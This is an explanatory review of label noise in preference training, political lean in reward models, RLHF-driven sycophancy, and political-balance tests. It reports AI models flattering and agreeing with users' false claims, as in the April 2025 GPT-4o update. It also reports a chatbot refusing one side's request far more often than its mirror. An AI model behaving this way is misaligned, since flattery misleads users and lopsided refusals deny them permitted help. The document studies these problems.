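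### Labels flipped at random

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped up to half of the labels in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset to measure how label errors affect a model. With 10% swapped, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. One model's accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% swapped and fell to chance only at 50%.

The gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank much sooner than accuracy fell, as the formula for random flips predicts. For one model, the gap halved when about 16% of labels were swapped, and for another, when about 33% were. A developer who watched only accuracy would probably not notice if a tenth of her labels were wrong. A model trained on pure noise ranked answers by length.

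*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports similar tolerance with human labels on a seven-point scale. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones didn't reduce the reward model's performance, and the model still learned something useful when half were random. These tests were milder than the fractions imply, because a random label often falls on the right side of the scale by chance. Only three of the seven points are on the wrong side, so replacing a quarter of the labels reverses about 11% of them.

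Label errors do more visible harm to chatbots trained directly on the labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used an AI judge to compare chatbots trained with DPO after some labels were flipped against one trained on the original labels. On a scale where 50 means the two did equally well, the chatbot trained with 10% of labels flipped scored 45.9, and the one with 30% flipped scored 34.5.

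The paper's own method gives less weight to labels to which the model assigns a low probability, and it scored between 53 and 55 at every flip rate. It may have done better than training on the original labels because those also contained errors. But the researchers had flipped at most half of the labels it flagged. Like the Dawid–Skene method, it could also give less weight to labels from a well-informed minority.

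### Labels flipped in a pattern

The clearest comparison between random and systematic errors comes from an experiment on science questions in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The researchers trained a student model on the answers of a supervisor that had only some of the student's information, so the student could reproduce all of the supervisor's answers, including the wrong ones. The student ended up hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers instead trained the student on true labels, with enough flipped at random to match the supervisor's error rate, it became much more accurate than its labels.

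They then combined the two by adding random flips to a supervisor's labels. The student recovered roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the flips, meaning it removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

In another test, every set of labels had the same error rate, but the sets differed in which labels were flipped, and results varied widely. The student often kept improving throughout training when the flips were random, but it soon began to learn the errors when the flips were on the longest questions.

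Biased errors also did more harm than random ones in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), which trained models on arithmetic. Models trained on their own earlier answers did worse than models trained on equally accurate data with random errors.

Corrections designed for random noise can backfire when errors follow a pattern. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), researchers flipped preference labels so that they rewarded short answers. When at least 20% were flipped, a method that explicitly models the noise did worse than ordinary DPO, which makes no correction. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested a method that learns which features of an answer make a flip likely. This method was more robust than the alternatives at every flip rate, but the researchers had made the flips themselves. A developer who doesn't know what misleads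 her raters would find it much harder to specify the right features.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* also tested what it calls systematic noise, which moves a rating by one step on the scale, as when a strict rater writes "slightly better" where a lenient one writes "better". Performance hardly changed even when this noise affected every label. The model can learn to adjust for strictness, much as V-Dem does for its experts, but this result gives no reason to expect it to correct a false belief.

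The harm from errors in training labels can go undetected when the test labels contain the same errors. In *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025), models seemed to perform well when tested this way, even with up to 25% of the labels wrong.

Another option is to avoid human labels altogether. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for a set of labels that fit together, so that the model can predict each one from the others. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained with this method scored about as well on average as a version trained on human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The method avoids errors that particular raters make, but popular misconceptions can also fit together well. Someone who rejects human-caused warming usually rejects several related claims, so the model could predict each of those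 answers from the rest.

### Fulay and colleagues' test of reward models

In the flipping experiments, researchers put errors into the labels. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) examined reward models for a political lean that nobody had deliberately introduced.

Researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and in a similar style. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that clean energy investment will create jobs and a more sustainable future, and the right-leaning statement is that clean energy subsidies distort the market and waste taxpayers' money. The researchers then had three public reward models score all the statements. Each model gave left-leaning statements a higher average score, and the gap was wider for larger models.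 The models also differed in their training data and methods, so size may not be why the gap widened.

The researchers then trained their own reward models on true and false statements instead of preferences. They used four datasets:

- facts about people, films and other subjects, from Wikipedia
- school-level science
- questions that tempt models to repeat popular misconceptions
- simple facts and falsehoods that other AI models had written, such as that orangutans are great apes or that Saturn is the fourth planet from the sun

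Researchers searched the datasets for political content, which made up about 2% of one and under 1% of the others, and removed it. They trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, five times on each dataset. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset.

If each combination were an independent coin toss, at least 11 of the 12 would come out on the left only 0.3% of the time. But all 12 used models from one family and the same political statements, so they provide much less evidence than 12 independent results would.

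The lean varied by topic. Each value in the table is the average score of right-leaning statements minus that of left-leaning ones, calculated by adding the paper's figure for the topic to its figure for the overall lean. The two columns use different scales, so only the direction of the lean and the order of topics can be compared between them.

| Topic | Three public reward models | Models trained on facts |
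|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Minimum wage | −0.60 | −0.01 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

On taxes, both the public models and the models trained on facts scored right-leaning statements higher. A rough calculation from the paper's standard errors suggests that chance could explain the difference in the public models but not in the models trained on facts. On the minimum wage, the public models scored left-leaning statements clearly higher, while the models trained on facts scored the two sides almost equally.

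Most of these statements can't be graded as true or false. "Paid family leave should be mandated by law" is a demand, and the claim that subsidies "waste" money combines a prediction with a judgment about what is worth buying. A higher score for the left-leaning statement is therefore not an error in itself. The study didn't test whether the model gave false factual claims higher scores than true ones, which would be an error.

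### Where the lean could come from

Raters may have contributed to the left lean of the three public models by rewarding left-leaning answers, or answers in a tone that left-leaning statements share. They can't be the whole explanation, because the models trained on facts leaned the same way without ever learning from preference labels. One of the public models, UltraRM, also comes from the makers of UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by GPT-4, so part of its lean may have come from those ratings.

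The lean could also come from the text that models are trained on before any labels. In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues found support for this possibility. They had reward models score every word in the models' vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma tended to give higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "love", and models built on Meta's Llama to words about individual achievement and choice, such as "freedom".

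To find out whether the labels were responsible, Christian and colleagues trained Gemma and Llama reward models on identical preference data. The difference narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. With about 100,000 or more comparisons, it became much smaller, but another team's models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000. (That team used a training method that may preserve more of the original model.)

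This is good evidence that a reward model's scores depend partly on what it learned before training on any labels. It is weaker evidence about politics, because scoring "love" above "freedom" doesn't place a model on the left or the right. Comparing two model families also can't reveal a lean that both picked up from similar text. Fulay and colleagues cite earlier work by Santurkar and colleagues, which found that models moved left after fine-tuning. If that holds generally, the pretraining text can't be the only source of the models' political lean.

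Style could explain the models' political lean if false statements and right-leaning statements use similar wording. To check, Fulay and colleagues trained a simple model that sees only sequences of up to three words. It leaned the same way as the larger models on the AI-written facts, so style may explain that result, but there was no clear relationship on the other three datasets.

The check can't detect subtler features such as a negative tone. Many of the published examples of false statements from the Wikipedia dataset are denials, such as the claim that Usain Bolt is "incapable of competing in sports". Several of the right-leaning examples are also negative, with complaints that a policy distorts, undermines or discourages something. A model that had learned to give negative sentences low scores would look left-leaning. GPT-3.5 may also have written the left-leaning statements better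 than the right-leaning ones. When the researchers had another model classify the statements, it gave the left-leaning ones an average 81% probability of being liberal, and the right-leaning ones only a 65% probability of being conservative.

Finally, models trained on facts may lean left partly because left-leaning positions agree with the facts more often on some topics. This is plausible for climate change, where left-leaning statements are more likely to accept what climate scientists have found. But if this explained the whole pattern, the models should lean most on topics where one side rejects established evidence. They leaned much further left on labor unions than on climate change, and they leaned right on the death penalty, although statements about unions and the death penalty depend heavily on values.

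Fulay and colleagues leave the cause open, and probably more than one of these explanations is right. Researchers could narrow them down by training the same models with the true and false labels swapped. If the political lean reversed, it would come from the style or substance of the true and false statements. If it stayed the same, it would come from the original model or from the way GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements.

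### How training can enlarge a small preference

A chatbot trained on a reward model can lean further than the raters did. Christian and colleagues give the standard formula for the result of such training. If the chatbot originally gives answer *y* to prompt *x* with probability π₀, and the reward model scores that answer *r*, the trained chatbot gives it with probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

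Here β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one.

Training can greatly amplify a modest preference among raters. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time before training, and raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that preference into a score gap of about 0.5. If answers differ in no other way that affects their scores, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by *e* to the power 0.5β, where β is how strongly training favors higher scores. The chatbot then agrees 29% of the time if β is 1, 65% if it is 4 and 97% if it is 10.

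*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how training on preference labels can make a chatbot agree with users more. At the start of training, agreement increases if agreeing answers score higher on average than the chatbot's other answers. In the paper's experiments, such gaps were common and changed behaviour in every set-up. The paper proposes reducing the reward for agreeing answers by just enough to stop agreement from increasing. On factual questions, this would prevent training from increasing false agreement, but it wouldn't correct false agreement that was there before.

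### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly blames user ratings for the sycophancy of a GPT‑4o update, which had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The post also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Experiments on raters have found the same preference, though less consistently. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

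Before releasing the update, OpenAI also tested it with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The automated evaluations generally looked good too, but none of the ones OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. The user test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users liked.

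OpenAI calls this an early assessment and didn't report an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so the incident can't show how much of the flattery came from user ratings. OpenAI also described changes in tone and emotional support, but gave no figures on whether the model agreed with more false claims.

### Tests of political balance

Developers and journalists now test chatbots for political balance. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes that a chatbot's answer on a controversial topic should have "maximum equal approval", meaning that the percentage of people who say the answer fairly includes their perspective should be the same on each side and as high as possible.

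Suppose one answer is approved by 85% of one side and 45% of the other, a second by 70% of each side, and a third by 60% of each. The second answer wins. This resembles bridging on Community Notes, but people judge whether an answer represents them fairly, even if they don't find it helpful or agree with it.

Stray argues that accuracy isn't a sufficient goal because a chatbot can mislead people with true facts. He also rejects training chatbots never to change anyone's mind, because they would have to hide good arguments and people should sometimes change their minds. He presents equal approval as a default for when nobody knows more specifically what a good answer would be.

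Another approach is to send a chatbot mirror-image requests, such as the same request for a Republican and for a Democrat, and compare the results. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports that Anthropic scored three of its Claude 5.5 models at 99% on its own even-handedness test in October 2026. The site, which describes itself as machine-run, found no prompt count, grader or margin of error for that score on the Anthropic pages it checked.

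It then ran a different test with 36 mirrored pairs. AI judges from outside Anthropic rated two of the Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. With so few pairs, the true rates could be from 82% to 100%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused the Republican version of one request for an email in 7 of 10 attempts, and the Democratic version in 1 of 10.

The Washington Post took a simpler approach in June 2026. It asked six chatbots political questions and recorded whether each answer contained arguments from the left, the right or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results:

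| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gab markets Arya as conservative, and Elon Musk has promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, yet both gave one-sided left-leaning answers more often than one-sided right-leaning ones. The results can't show whether preference labels, the original training text or something else caused this. The Decoder suggests that Grok may have learned from the same data as its rivals, or from their outputs.

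Anthropic's 99% and the table's 43% are compatible because they come from different tests, as well as different model versions. A chatbot that writes an equally good speech for each party passes a mirror test, but it can still give only one side's arguments when someone asks whether taxes should rise. Under the Post's test, that answer would count as one-sided.

None of these tests measures whether an answer is true, and The Decoder points out that some right-leaning positions in the Post's test conflict with scientific consensus. Suppose a user asks whether human activity is warming the climate. One chatbot gives both sides equal space and concludes that scientists are undecided. The Post's method would count this answer as balanced, and many people on both sides might say it includes their view fairly, even though its conclusion is false. Another chatbot says yes and explains the evidence,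 which is accurate but could easily count as one-sided.

A third answer could say yes, describe accurately what doubters believe, and explain why climate scientists reject it. This answer might win more approval from doubters without giving up the correct conclusion, though probably less than the answer that calls scientists undecided. Balance and accuracy conflict much less on the question of whether a minimum wage reduces employment, because an accurate answer has to mention that economists disagree.
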